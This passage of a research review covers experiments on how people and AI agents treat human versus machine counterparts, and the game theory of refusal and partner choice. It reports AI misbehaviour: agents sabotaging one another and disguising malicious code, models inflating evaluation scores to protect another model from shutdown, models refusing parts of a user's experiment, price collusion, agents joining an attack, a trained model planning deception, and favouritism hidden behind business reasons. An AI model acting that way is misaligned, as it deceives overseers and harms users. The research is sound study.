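Conversation alone doesn't remove the penalty, since Wang and colleagues' agents could all talk. Conversation seems to do more when the two players will meet again. Anwar and Georgalos had 234 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in a laboratory, most of them against OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Each game with the same partner had an 80% chance of continuing after every round, so games lasted five rounds on average. Mutual cooperation earned each player 30 points a round and mutual defection 17. If only one player defected, the defector got 37 and the other player got 0.

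Even a selfish player has good reason to cooperate in this game. Suppose the partner cooperates until the player first defects, then never cooperates again. Cooperating throughout earns an average of 150 points (5 × 30), while defecting from the start earns an average of 105: 37 in the first round and 68 (4 × 17) in the rest. The player may not know whether the partner will cooperate, but a conversation can resolve that uncertainty.

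Without any chat, participants cooperated with GPT-5.2 in 49% of rounds. A single exchange of messages before each game raised this to 84%, and chatting before every round raised it only to 85%. Earlier work with the same payoffs found that extra chat increases cooperation further between humans, because they use it to repair agreements. Participants had little to repair with GPT-5.2, which cooperated in the first round of at least nine games out of ten. When cooperation broke down, the human had nearly always defected first.

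A final group of participants chatted with another human before every round. They cooperated about 8 percentage points less than those who chatted with GPT-5.2, a gap at the edge of statistical significance that was no longer clear in the last three games. So people who could talk to their partner showed no machine penalty, and perhaps a slight preference for the machine. But the experiment had no group of humans who played each other without chatting, so it can't show whether conversation removed a penalty. People may also have cooperated more with GPT-5.2 partly because it behaved better than human partners did.

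People cooperated at similar rates with human and machine partners but played differently. Anwar and Georgalos estimated which strategies best fitted each group's choices. With a human partner, 40% played tit-for-tat, the most common strategy, and 15% cooperated unconditionally. With GPT-5.2, tit-for-tat disappeared and 40% cooperated unconditionally. These estimates are rough, because a tit-for-tat player whose partner always cooperates makes the same choices as an unconditional cooperator. If they are right, people monitored the machine less closely than they would a human, whereas distrust would predict closer monitoring.

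Earlier experiments also found that people cooperate more with machines that communicate. Anwar and Georgalos cite 2018 work by Crandall and colleagues in which giving a program a set of ready-made phrases roughly doubled mutual cooperation, raising it to the level seen between humans. In *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2023), about 60% to 80% of participants cooperated with a partner that proposed cooperation and kept its word, whether the partner was human or AI.

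### Groups in which nobody sees who did what

Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, looked for the penalty in groups of three people and a bot. Each group played ten rounds of a public goods game. Every player had 100 tokens per round, and the experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.5. The bot contributed everything, contributed nothing or matched the group's previous average. The experimenters told some groups that the bot was a human and others that it was an AI, while keeping its rule the same.

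The label made no significant difference among the 236 participants. Contributions started at around 40 to 50 tokens and fell to between 30 and 40, as they usually do in this game. The data rule out a label effect larger than about 4 tokens. The label also made no significant difference in a single prisoner's dilemma that participants played afterwards with a member of their group. Excluding the 19% of participants who doubted what they were told about the group did not change the findings.

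Participants saw only the group's total contribution, not what each member gave, which limits how far this result generalises. They could not reward or punish the bot without doing the same to the two other humans, so anyone who resented the bot had no way to act on that resentment. Groups contributed only slightly more when the bot gave everything than when it gave nothing, and people who respond so little to a group member's behaviour are unlikely to respond much to whether it is labelled human or machine.

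Playing in a group does not by itself remove the penalty, since the public goods experiment with nearly 2,000 people mentioned earlier found one. Atella-Suri and Kube also found lower contributions in groups, although their participants were reacting to several people who might use AI rather than to one machine among humans.

### Bargaining when a human gets the machine's share

Von Schenk and colleagues found that people share much more with a machine when a human receives its earnings. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) tested whether this also holds in bargaining. Two players had up to three stages to agree on how to split 100 points. The first player made an offer, the second could accept it or make a counter-offer, and the first could then accept that or make a final offer. If they still disagreed, both got nothing. With each new stage, the first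 player's points kept only 60% of their value and the second player's only 40%.

Working backwards gives the offer that a purely selfish player would make:

1. In the third stage the first player could demand all 100 points. After two delays these would be worth 0.6 × 0.6 × 100 = 36.
2. In the second stage the second player must therefore offer 60, which is worth 0.6 × 60 = 36 to the first player. The second player keeps 40, worth 0.4 × 40 = 16.
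3. In the first stage the first player needs to offer only 16, and keeps 84.

A first offer above 16 means the proposer either wants to be fair or fears that the other side will reject a low offer. Participants offered more to humans than to an AI agent based on GPT. Telling them that the AI's earnings might go towards another participant's payment did not significantly raise their offers, but it made them accept the AI's unfair offers significantly more often and reach agreement sooner. When no human stood to benefit, they were about as willing to accept an unfair offer from the AI as from a person.

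Fu and colleagues suggest that concern for the beneficiary had little effect on offers because the first player had a strong bargaining position, whereas responders could see directly that rejecting an offer might cost someone money. On this evidence, a seller's AI agent that mentions the human it works for may not get better opening offers, but buyers may be more willing to accept its terms.

People do not always accept unfair offers more readily from a machine than from a human. In another experiment that Fu and colleagues cite, Borthakur and colleagues had people play a repeated ultimatum game. Participants rejected offers that put them at a disadvantage more often when the offers came from an AI than from a human.

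### Differences between countries

The penalty also varies by country. In two classic games, people in the United States cooperated significantly less with artificial agents than with humans, while people in Japan cooperated equally with both. Americans felt bad about exploiting a cooperative human but not a machine, whereas Japanese participants felt much the same about either. This supports the idea that guilt keeps people from exploiting humans, and that the penalty appears where people don't feel that guilt about exploiting machines.

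Some evidence suggests that Japanese people do distinguish between humans and machines. In Fu and colleagues' experiment at the University of Osaka, participants made lower offers to the AI than to humans. An older experiment, *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion*, included participants from Japan and the United States. Those who faced a counterpart from the other culture cooperated 41% of the time if it was human and 34% if it was a machine. The counterpart's emotional expressions made a bigger difference. Participants cooperated 45% of the time when these signalled cooperation and 29% when they signalled competition.

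### When the penalty appears, shrinks or reverses

People are most likely to cooperate less with machines than with humans when they can gain at the machine's expense without consequences. A large drop in sharing fits this pattern, as does defection against a machine that people expect to cooperate. Driving may be an everyday example, since a driver who expects an automated car to brake can safely push in front of it. *To cooperate or not to cooperate* (2026) pools 24 articles, with 5,778 participants, and finds that people drive less cooperatively around automated vehicles than around human-driven ones (*g* = −0.19). More recent studies found more cooperation, perhaps because drivers are getting used to automated cars or because research methods have changed.

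The penalty can also appear when nobody stands to gain from it, if people can't predict what the machine will do. This second kind should be easier to remove, and one exchange of messages or a record of the machine's past behavior may be enough. Neither would deter someone who already expects the machine to cooperate and means to exploit it. That kind of exploitation seems to decrease when the machine stops cooperating with people who exploit it, when both sides value their future interactions, or when a human visibly bears the loss.

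Cases in which people treat machines better than they treat other people are rarer and less certain. The 8-point advantage of GPT-5.2 is one candidate. Another comes from Zhou and colleagues, who found that people in contests and other oppositional settings were more satisfied with the interaction when the opponent was a machine. In cooperative settings, people were equally satisfied with a machine or a human.

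The experiments that found no penalty changed several of these conditions at once. GPT-5.2 could talk, played repeatedly with the same person and behaved unusually well, while the fair agents could talk and sometimes withheld cooperation. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When Trust Collides*, came closer to changing only the label. They had 30 people play 50 rounds against each of three opponents, described as a human, a rule-based program and a language model. All three were the same version of GPT-4, yet the description alone changed most of the measures of cooperation. Participants could not chat with their opponents, so the experiment does not show whether a label would still matter between partners who can talk and expect to meet again.

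## How AI agents treat humans and other machines

AI agents built on language models also treat humans and machines differently, at least when the prompt specifies which the counterpart is. The cause is harder to identify than in people, who can report how they felt about exploiting a machine, because a language model has learned from a vast amount of text about both humans and machines, and one word in a prompt can cause any of it to influence the model's response.

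Three things could explain why an agent treats humans and machines differently. The model may have a *preference*, giving more weight to what one type of counterpart receives. It may be acting on a *forecast*, if it predicts that humans and machines will play differently and picks the best reply to each. Or its choice may be a *reaction to wording*, where the phrasing of the prompt changes what it does for reasons that have little to do with the counterpart.

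Experiments can help distinguish these explanations. If the counterpart has no decision to make, a forecast of its play can't explain the model's choice. Experimenters can also ask the model for its forecast and check whether its choice follows from that forecast. If an effect disappears when the same facts are worded differently, it was probably a reaction to wording. Responding to a label is not in itself a reaction to wording, since the label may be the only information an agent has about its counterpart.

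### Splitting points between two groups

In Wang and colleagues' allocation experiment with 64 agents, the recipients made no decisions, so forecasts of their behaviour could have had little influence on the agents' choices. In each trial an agent chose one of 13 columns, each giving some points to one recipient and some to another. The agent received nothing. Column 7 treated the two recipients alike, and lower-numbered columns favoured the first. When the recipients came from different groups, the first was always a member of the agent's own group.

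The researchers used three sets of payoffs, which differed in how much the other group lost for each point the agent's own group gained. The table gives the average column chosen when the recipients came from different groups.

| Loss to the other group per point gained | Payoffs in column 1 | Other group is AI | Other group is human | Other group is human, but agents doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
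| About 2 points | 12 and −21 | 4.67 | 6.73 | 6.02 |
| About 1 point | 18 and 6 | 4.17 | 6.72 | 2.88 |
| About half a point | 19 and −14 | 2.84 | 6.95 | 2.22 |

For comparison, when both recipients came from the same group, the average choice was between 6.5 and 7.1 in the first two conditions. Among machines, the agents favoured their own group more when this took fewer points from the other group, as would be expected if they had a preference. When favouritism took the least from the other group, their average choice was close to column 3, which gives 11 points to one side and takes 10 from the other. They still moved away from the middle when each point gained took about two from the other group.

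But the prompts also cast each agent as a boarding-school pupil in a group named by a letter. One agent said it chose the most extreme column because it wanted to support "my classmate in Group A". The favouritism followed the group letter, not a machine label, and some of it may come from familiar stories about school rivalry. It also grew over repeated trials, as agents wrote notes to themselves and reread them.

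When the prompts described the other group as human, the agents split points about evenly between a human in that group and a machine in their own. They therefore treated humans better than they had treated machines in the other group, but no better than machines in their own group. The agents never had to choose between a human outsider and a machine outsider, so the experiment cannot show that they valued humans more. The human label may instead have stopped them from thinking in terms of rival groups.

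When the researchers planted false beliefs in the agents about whether their counterparts were human, as an attacker could, the favouritism returned, even though the task still described the recipients as human. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model has learned a norm of fairness towards humans that applies only when it believes a human is present. They describe the agents as uncertain, but the manipulation pushed the agents towards believing that nobody was human, and ordinary doubt might have a weaker effect. A safeguard that made agents treat unverified claims about identity as uncertain brought their choices back to neutral. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so newer models may behave differently.

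*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) cites 2024 work by Xie and colleagues in which most language-model agents sent less money to AI counterparts than to humans in trust games. This resembles the machine penalty in people, but the agents may also have sent less because they expected AI counterparts to return less.

### Expecting machines to reason further

Forecasts of what others will do are easiest to see in a game where players have nobody to favour. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) uses a game in which each player names a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two thirds of the average wins. If the others guess at random, the average is 50 and the best guess is about 33. If the others all guess 33, the best guess is about 22, and if they all guess 22, it is about 15. Repeating this reasoning without end leads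 to 0.

Kim ran 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 50 times against each of three kinds of opponent: humans, other AI models, and AI models "like you". Kim classes 21 of the models as telling the opponents apart, and their median guess was 20 against humans and 0 against both kinds of AI. Twelve of these usually guessed 0 against any AI. Others adjusted their guesses less. Claude Sonnet 4.5's median guesses, for example, were 20 against humans, 9 against other AIs and 7.5 against AIs like itself.

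Some older and smaller models made no distinction. GPT-3.5 Turbo typically guessed 50 against every opponent. But two of the seven models outside Kim's main group, Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Lite version, guessed lower against AIs than against humans. They failed Kim's test only because they guessed higher against AIs like themselves than against other AIs. Counting these two with the main group, 23 of the 28 models distinguished humans from machines.

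A lower guess doesn't benefit the other players, so a preference for humans or machines cannot explain the difference. The models seem to predict that humans will stop after one or two steps of reasoning and that machines will continue. Their prediction for humans is reasonable, since people most often guess around 22 to 33, and the best guess is 20 if the others average 30.

The models are worse at predicting other machines. If one copy of each of the 28 models had played in the same game, each making its average guess against other AIs, the overall average would have been about 8.6 and the winning number about 5.8. A guess of 9 would have beaten a guess of 0, so the models that guessed 0 overestimated how far other machines reason.

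Kim interprets the results as evidence that the models are self-aware and believe machines are more rational than people. A simpler explanation is that this is a textbook game, and the models were trained on both the theoretical answer and accounts of how people play. Guesses fell only about 1 point further on average for AIs "like you", and Kim acknowledges that this phrase and other prompt details may have influenced them.

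An agent could discriminate against machines without disliking them if it predicts that they will defect more often than humans. Defection is the dominant strategy in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. An agent that expects machines to play this strategy and humans to be kinder will treat humans better if it cooperates only with counterparts it expects to cooperate.

### Playing against themselves

In Long and Teplica's public goods game, the effect of telling a model that it was playing against itself depended heavily on the prompt. With the first set of prompts, a model's average contribution differed by up to about 4 points out of 10 depending on whether it was told it faced "another AI agent" or itself. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 was told to be selfish and its opponent, GPT-4o, was told to put collective welfare first. Sonnet 4 contributed 3.9 points more when the prompt named its opponent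 as Sonnet 4 than when it said "another AI agent". With the second set of prompts, it contributed 0.3 points less.

Long and Teplica had rephrased the instructions, stopped asking for reasoning, and stopped repeating the rules and the opponent's name before every round. Because they made all three changes together, they could not say which mattered most. The repetition had clearly influenced some of Sonnet 4's reasoning, though. In a few dozen of the 18,000 rounds, the model commented on the reminders, once noting that it had reached the seventh, or took the restated rules as a hint to reconsider its strategy.

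Part of the original effect may still have come from models predicting what the other player would do. For three of the four models, contributions differed by 2 to 3 points in the first round, before either player had seen the other's choices. Some models also wrote that both players had similar reasoning abilities. But if they expected a copy of themselves to make the same choice, they should have contributed more whenever they thought they were playing with one, and they often contributed less.

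Long and Teplica also had each model play in a group of four real copies. Sonnet 4 with cooperative instructions contributed up to about 2.5 points more when the prompt identified the others as Sonnet 4. In both two-player experiments, it had contributed slightly less when the prompt identified its opponent as Sonnet 4 and the opponent also had cooperative instructions. Llama 4 Maverick with selfish instructions contributed less when the prompt identified the others as copies. Five of the 12 comparisons showed no statistically significant difference. These results do not clearly show a stable preference for copies.

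Other evidence points more clearly towards greater cooperation among similar models. Cassel and colleagues cite 2026 work by Kundu and colleagues in which models were more likely to cooperate with another model if the prompt described it as highly similar to them. Long and Teplica never described an opponent as human, so their results concern only distinctions among machines.

### Favour for a model's own family

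Agents from different developers may treat other machines differently. Cassel and colleagues placed Kimi K3, Grok 4.3, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 in seven work settings and recorded how often each one helped, comforted or protected another model. In one setting, the tested model managed a subagent that was receiving abusive comments on its code. In another, the tested model had filled a shared queue with its own jobs, and a newcomer could make progress only if the tested model gave up some places. Opus 4.8 helped, comforted or protected the other model 38% of the time, and the other tested models did so 27% to 32% of the time.

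Claude and Gemini treated members of their own family better than other models, while Grok treated other Grok models worse. Averaged across settings, the gap between own-family and other-family recipients was at most 13 percentage points. Claude favoured its own family in five of the seven settings, but in one of these the effect did not reappear when the researchers repeated the test. Gemini's favouritism came mainly from two settings.

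To separate the effect of the other agent's name from that of its behaviour, the researchers swapped labels in a procurement task in which Claude could give resources to another agent. Claude shared with GPT-5.5 labelled as Opus 4.8 in 51% of cases, but with Opus 4.8 labelled as GPT-5.5 in only 15%. Across all combinations, the label had a clear effect on sharing and the actual model did not, even though the two models behaved differently.

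Claude rated both models at about 75 out of 100 for capability, so expected competence does not seem to explain this result. It might expect a model of its own family to have compatible aims, but its explanations did not mention trusting particular models more. It justified sharing as a way to maximise efficiency in 76% of sessions with a peer labelled Claude, and justified keeping resources by its need to focus on its own task in 87% of sessions with a peer labelled as another model. An owner reading these explanations would see an ordinary business reason and could easily miss the favouritism.

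Some of Claude's behaviour looked like concern for the AI systems that might be harmed. When monitoring conversations, it always stepped in to stop one agent from abusing another if this left fewer than three other conversations unreviewed. It stepped in less often as that number rose. When users asked it to design potentially harmful experiments on other models, it voiced more concern about larger models. Across 66 models, the rank correlation between concern and model size was 0.86, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly.

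But Claude also raised more concerns when the user described the same kind of experiment as AI welfare research rather than safety research. This is closer to a reaction to wording than to concern for the other model. Cassel and colleagues measure only *apparent* regard for another model's welfare, and they suspect that Claude's regard may not be deeply internalised.

The favouritism may also be specific to certain tasks. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, had language models score stories and found that they only slightly favoured stories by models from their own family. Where favouritism appears, it can harm people. Cassel and colleagues give the example of a lender's agent that offers less credit to customers whose agents run on a different model.

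The recipients in all seven settings were machines, so these results don't show whether an agent that favours its own model family would treat a human better or worse than an unfamiliar model.

### Learning to distrust people

An agent can also learn to discriminate against humans, depending on what it has read about them. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson's *Social Priors* (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on synthetic articles, reports and forum posts about people who use AI assistants. Each copy's texts covered the same 1,625 scenarios but gave the users different motives. Users mostly want to help others in the *prosocial* model's texts and to exploit others in the *antisocial* model's texts.

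Both models then played the sender in the trust game, starting with $10. Before choosing, they saw a record of ten past exchanges. In the table below, "random device" means a device decided how much to return, while a person still received the rest.

| Who decides the return | Past returns | Prosocial model sends | Antisocial model sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | Generous | About $8.60 | $7.30 |
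| A person who uses an AI assistant | Generous | About $8.60 | $3.70 |
| A random device | Generous | $8.90 | $9.00 |
| A person | Exploitative | $4.30 | $0.08 |
| A random device | Exploitative | $5.40 | $7.19 |

The antisocial model sent about half as much to someone who used an AI assistant as to a person with no such description, although the two recipients had equally generous records. Low expected returns don't explain the gap, because both models predicted that the AI user would return about $15 if sent all $10. A sender who predicts that and cares only about money should send everything.

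The random device counts as a very crude machine counterpart if a counterpart's type depends on who or what chooses its actions. The antisocial model sent most of its money to the device and almost none to the exploitative person, although both had the same record of poor returns. This also suggests that the model was doing more than forecasting returns. It seems to have been averse to dealing with a person who had chosen to exploit others, beyond the money it stood to lose.

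Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with a second model, OLMo-3.1-32B. After antisocial training and an exploitative record, it sent $3.50 to the device and $1.50 to a person, so it too treated the person worse. However, OLMo's prosocial version sent the device more than its antisocial version did, at $6.50, whereas Qwen's antisocial version had sent the device more. The finding that distrust focuses on people is therefore better supported than the exact pattern of transfers seen with Qwen.

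Reading about exploitative users lowered OLMo's trust in strangers but not Qwen's. Antisocial training reduced the amount OLMo sent to a stranger from $2.30 to $1.10, while both trained versions of Qwen sent more than the original model when they had no record of the counterpart. The gap between the two Qwen versions was smaller when the counterpart was an AI agent than when it was a person, which is consistent with the training texts being about people.

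The antisocial model also attributed bad intentions to the person asking in 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the researchers' other models. Yet it helped with malicious requests more often than the original model did.

A small amount of training text can change which view of users a model endorses. When antisocial documents made up 1% of the training text, the model endorsed their view 64% of the time, compared with 13% after training on ordinary web text alone. Developers publish reports on how people misuse AI, and later models may train on them.

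The effects extended to counterparts that the training texts never described. In a simulated fishery, five agents shared a stock of fish that recovered each month if they left enough behind. Four ordinary agents and one prosocial agent kept the fishery going for a full year in 14 of 15 runs. When an antisocial agent replaced the prosocial one, every run ended early, and in the first month of each run the antisocial agent privately planned to mislead the others. The agents did not vary their behaviour by type of counterpart in this test, so the training had changed how the model dealt with others in general.

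### Mistaking conflicting instructions for hostility

An agent may also treat a counterpart differently depending on why it thinks the counterpart is interfering with its work. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of one Claude model each tried to rewrite the same program in a different language. At first, none knew that the others existed, and each kept interfering with the others' work.

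The agents soon assumed that somebody was obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, shut down each other's programs and disguised their own malicious code as another agent's. But in some runs, agents worked out that the others were following conflicting instructions. They then often apologised, removed the malicious code, agreed a truce and asked a human to intervene.

Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model. Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. The counterparts were always copies of the agent, so the change in behaviour did not come from learning whether they were human or machine. It is consistent with agents acting on how they expect a counterpart to behave. An agent that expects more sabotage has reason to strike first, while one that expects a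 colleague with incompatible orders can negotiate.

Anthropic observed which agents came to understand the conflict but did not vary that understanding. Models that are good at working out others' goals may also be more restrained for other reasons. In some Mythos runs, the agents reached a truce only after one had locked the others out, so a capable model could still use force before it understood the situation.

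Beliefs about whether the counterpart was human or machine may also have played a part. When an agent running on Mythos Preview considered cutting off the other users' access, it worried that this could harm "real colleagues". It may have thought they were people, but its reasoning leaves this uncertain.

### How often AI agents refuse machines

None of these studies reports an AI agent refusing to deal with a counterpart because the counterpart was a machine. Most gave the agent no way to refuse. Wang and colleagues' agents had to choose a column, and Kim's models had to name a number. A model that contributed nothing in Long and Teplica's game was defecting rather than refusing to play.

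Claude came closest to refusing when it withheld resources in the procurement task. It gave nothing in 85% of cases when its counterpart was Opus 4.8 labeled as GPT-5.5, and in 49% when it was GPT-5.5 labeled as Opus 4.8. Both counterparts were machines, so Claude was discriminating by model family. In the trust game, the antisocial model's average of 8 cents was almost a refusal. But in that game, the agent turned away a human with a bad record and dealt with a device that had the same record.

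Agents in Anthropic's experiment sometimes locked others out or withdrew from the conflict, but they did so because of what the others were doing, and none of their rivals were human. Cassel and colleagues also cite a simulation by Masumori and Ikegami in which GPT-4o attacked other agents in 83% of trials when resources were scarce. That simulation had no human counterparts either, so neither study can show a bias against machines.

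Models have sometimes refused a human's request for the sake of another machine. In Cassel and colleagues' research setting, some models declined to build parts of an experiment that might distress the model under study. The researchers also cite work by Potter and colleagues in which all eight models tested acted to protect another model from shutdown, for instance by inflating its evaluation scores.

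Agents can also cooperate with other machines too readily. Anthropic put between three and eight agents in a market where each sold the same product and tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they could not communicate directly, they still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. The market had no human sellers, so it is unclear whether the agents would have colluded as easily with people.

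Agents cooperated more closely, and on a much larger scale, in a real incident in 2026. According to Cassel and colleagues, roughly 700 agents joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face that was outside the scope of their task. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that they joined out of "a general inclination to help their peers". The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports no evidence so far that any agent tried to report or stop the swarm. Because those agents were helping peers in a shared effort, their behaviour is weak evidence about how an agent would treat a machine that bargains for somebody else.

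## Refusing to deal and choosing partners

Most of the evidence on refusal comes from people rather than AI agents. Knowing what an agent would do if it cared only about its own payoff helps in judging whether a refusal makes sense.

### When refusing pays

Let *q* be the chance that the counterpart cooperates. In the donation game, an agent that cooperates always pays *c* and receives *b* with probability *q*, so it earns *qb* − *c* on average. If *L* is its outside option, it should refuse when

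*qb* − *c* < *L*, or equivalently *q* < (*L* + *c*)/*b*

With a benefit of 3, a cost of 1 and an outside option of 0, the agent should refuse any counterpart whose probability of cooperating is below one third. If it could earn 1 elsewhere, the threshold rises to two thirds. If it could earn more than 2, it should refuse even a counterpart that is certain to cooperate. A camera buyer with ten other listings can therefore reasonably refuse a seller it would accept if there were no others.

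This test applies to an agent that would cooperate if it dealt at all, perhaps because its owner has forbidden it to cheat. An agent willing to defect earns *qb*, which is *c* more than it would get by cooperating, so it gains by refusing only if *qb* is less than *L*. This can't happen when the outside option is 0, because a defector never earns less than 0.

Game theorists make refusal a real alternative to defection by giving it its own payoff. *Cooperation in the spatial prisoner's dilemma game with probabilistic abstention* (Cardinot, Griffith and colleagues, 2018) describes the *optional prisoner's dilemma*, in which each player can cooperate, defect or abstain. If either abstains, both receive *L*, which is worse than mutual cooperation but better than mutual defection. In the donation game with the same benefit and cost, *L* must therefore lie between 0 and 2. The table shows what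 each move earns when *L* is 0.5.

| Chance that the counterpart cooperates | Cooperate | Defect | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 30% | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 80% | 1.4 | 2.4 | 0.5 |

An agent that would cooperate should refuse when *q*, the chance that its counterpart cooperates, is below one half, while a selfish agent should refuse only when *q* is below one sixth. An agent that refuses a counterpart with a 30% chance of cooperating is probably unwilling to defect, since defecting would earn it 0.4 more on average than refusing.

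Refusal also helps selfish players who expect each other to defect. If both defect, each gets 0, but if either refuses, each gets 0.5. Szabó and Hauert, in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma games with optional participation*, call refusal an "escape hatch" from mutual defection.

Orbell and Dawes (1993), in *Social Welfare, Cooperators' Advantage, and the Option of Not Playing the Game*, found that when people in their laboratory could choose whether to enter particular prisoner's dilemmas, those who intended to cooperate were more willing to enter than those who intended to defect. If both groups had the same beliefs about others, the defectors should have been keener, because they need less confidence that the other player will cooperate. The cooperators were no better at recognising defectors, so they must have been more optimistic about other people or have valued something besides the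 money. Because they were more willing to enter, they met each other more often, which raised both total earnings and their own earnings relative to those of defectors.

The payoff test covers a single deal, but an agent that expects many deals may still benefit from accepting a first deal with a negative expected payoff. Suppose the outside option is 0 and the agent thinks there is a 30% chance that a new kind of machine seller always cooperates and a 70% chance that it never does. One deal is worth 0.3 × 3 − 1 = −0.1, so an agent that can make only one should refuse. If it could make ten, it can try one and stop if the machine cheats. Ten successful deals earn 2 each and a failed trial loses 1, so the trial is worth 0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 1 = 5.3.

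### What type adds once conduct is visible

The payoff test does not include whether the counterpart is human or machine. An agent that cares only about its own payoff can use a "human" or "machine" label only as evidence about *q*, and the label becomes less useful as the agent sees more of the counterpart's behavior.

Suppose reliable counterparts cooperate 90% of the time and unreliable ones 30%, and that 80% of humans but 40% of machines are reliable. By Bayes' rule, each cooperative act triples the odds that a counterpart is reliable, because reliable counterparts cooperate three times as often. Each defection divides those odds by seven, because unreliable counterparts defect 70% of the time and reliable ones 10%. The table shows the resulting chance that the counterpart will cooperate next time.

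| What the agent has seen | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Only the label | 78% | 54% |
| One cooperative act | 85% | 70% |
| Three cooperative acts in a row | 89% | 87% |
| One defection | 52% | 35% |

If the agent's outside option is 1, its threshold is 67%. If it knows only the counterpart's label, it should accept humans and refuse machines. But it should accept a machine that has cooperated once and refuse a human who has defected once. After a counterpart has cooperated three times, the label changes the estimate by less than 3 percentage points.

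The label is also less useful if the agent has to guess it. In the earlier example of an agent that judges type from a chat, 62% of the counterparts it flagged as machines were human. With the figures used here, a flagged counterpart would cooperate 0.62 × 78% + 0.38 × 54% ≈ 69% of the time, so the agent should accept it. But a record can mislead too, because a developer can replace the model behind a machine overnight without changing its record.

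Evidence from labour markets suggests that people rely less on labels as they learn about individuals. Altonji and Pierret (2001) reasoned in *Employer Learning and Statistical Discrimination* that if firms judge young workers by easily observed characteristics such as education, those characteristics should affect wages less as firms learn how productive each worker is. Data on young American men supported this prediction.

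Something similar can happen with refusals. For *Reducing Discrimination with Reviews in the Sharing Economy*, researchers sent booking requests from invented guests to 1,801 hosts on Airbnb, the home-rental site. Hosts were 19.2 percentage points less likely to accept guests with African American-sounding names than those with white-sounding names. A positive review on the guest's page significantly reduced this gap. These studies are about how people treat other people, so they are only indirect evidence about machines.

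An agent can't judge a new counterpart by its past conduct if it has no record of that conduct. Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2025), in *Repeated games with partner choice*, model players who can leave a partner after any round but know nothing about a new partner's past. If everyone cooperates from the start, a player can defect, leave and do the same to the next partner. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, this earns 3 a round, compared with 2 for players who cooperate with each other. The model therefore has no equilibrium in which everyone cooperates from the first round. One strategy that can be sustained in equilibrium is to defect at first and cooperate only with a partner who stays. A label that helped identify reliable strangers would be most valuable at the first meeting.

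People seem to consider more than payoffs when they choose partners. In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022), 301 people played a coin-collecting game with an AI agent and then chose whether to play again with the same agent or alone. Their impressions of the agent predicted this choice better than the score they had just earned. They were more likely to stay with an agent that seemed warm and well-intentioned, while its apparent competence made no clear difference. Relying on warmth may have been sensible, since one round's score is a poor guide to the next. All the partners were machines, so the experiment does not show whether people would judge a human by the same standard.

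### Choosing between humans and bots

Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*, had human and machine *candidates* compete to be chosen in three studies with 975 participants. In each round, a *selector* received 10 points, sent the same question to two candidates and read their replies. The selector could then keep the points or give them all to one candidate. The experimenters tripled the points it gave away, and the chosen candidate returned as many of the 30 as it liked. A selector that cared only about its earnings should have refused both candidates if it expected less than 10 points back from each.

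Most groups contained five human selectors, five human candidates and five bots. The bots ran on GPT-4o, with instructions that explained the rules but suggested no strategy. Pairings changed every round and players were anonymous, so selectors could learn about candidates in general but not about any individual. After each round, selectors saw how much both the chosen and the unchosen candidate had decided to return.

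In the first study, the researchers did not tell participants that some candidates were bots. Bots returned 19.1 points on average and humans 11.4. Yet selectors chose bots in 41% of rounds and humans in 45%, and kept their points in the rest. They could have told the two apart by the length of their replies, which averaged 120 characters for bots and 48 for humans. A selector who always chose the longer reply would have picked the most profitable candidate in 76% of rounds. Even in the second half of the game, the real selectors did so in only 63%.

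Selectors had noticed that some candidates were generous but had not worked out which ones. They expected 13.7 points from bots and 12.8 from humans. In *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, which covers the first two studies, Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues add that selectors' estimates for humans became less accurate with experience. In the first round, selectors expected 11.8 points from humans, who returned 12.9. By the last round, they expected 13.7, but humans returned only 9.7.

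The researchers explain this with a learning model in which each surprise changes the selector's estimate:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (points returned − points expected)

In their version, a surprise from one type of candidate can also change the estimate for the other. Suppose a selector expects 13 points from a bot and gets 19. If the learning rate from bots to humans is 0.2, the selector's estimate for humans rises by 1.2 points without any new evidence about humans. When type was hidden, the bots' generosity raised selectors' estimates for humans, and the humans' lack of generosity lowered the estimates for bots.

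In the second study, participants knew that some candidates could be bots, and in half of the groups icons showed which ones. Selectors who saw the icons avoided bots at first, choosing them 36% of the time and humans 53% in the first two rounds. In the second half of the game, they chose bots 54% of the time and humans 39%.

Selectors avoided bots early on even though they did not expect bots to return less than humans. In the first two rounds, they expected 13.7 points from bots and 12.1 from humans, a difference that was not statistically significant. Their avoidance looks more like a dislike of dealing with bots than like statistical discrimination.

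Despite the competition, human candidates in the groups with icons returned less in later rounds, which kept their earnings up even though selectors chose them less often. The humans were anonymous, so a generous one could do little to stand out from the rest.

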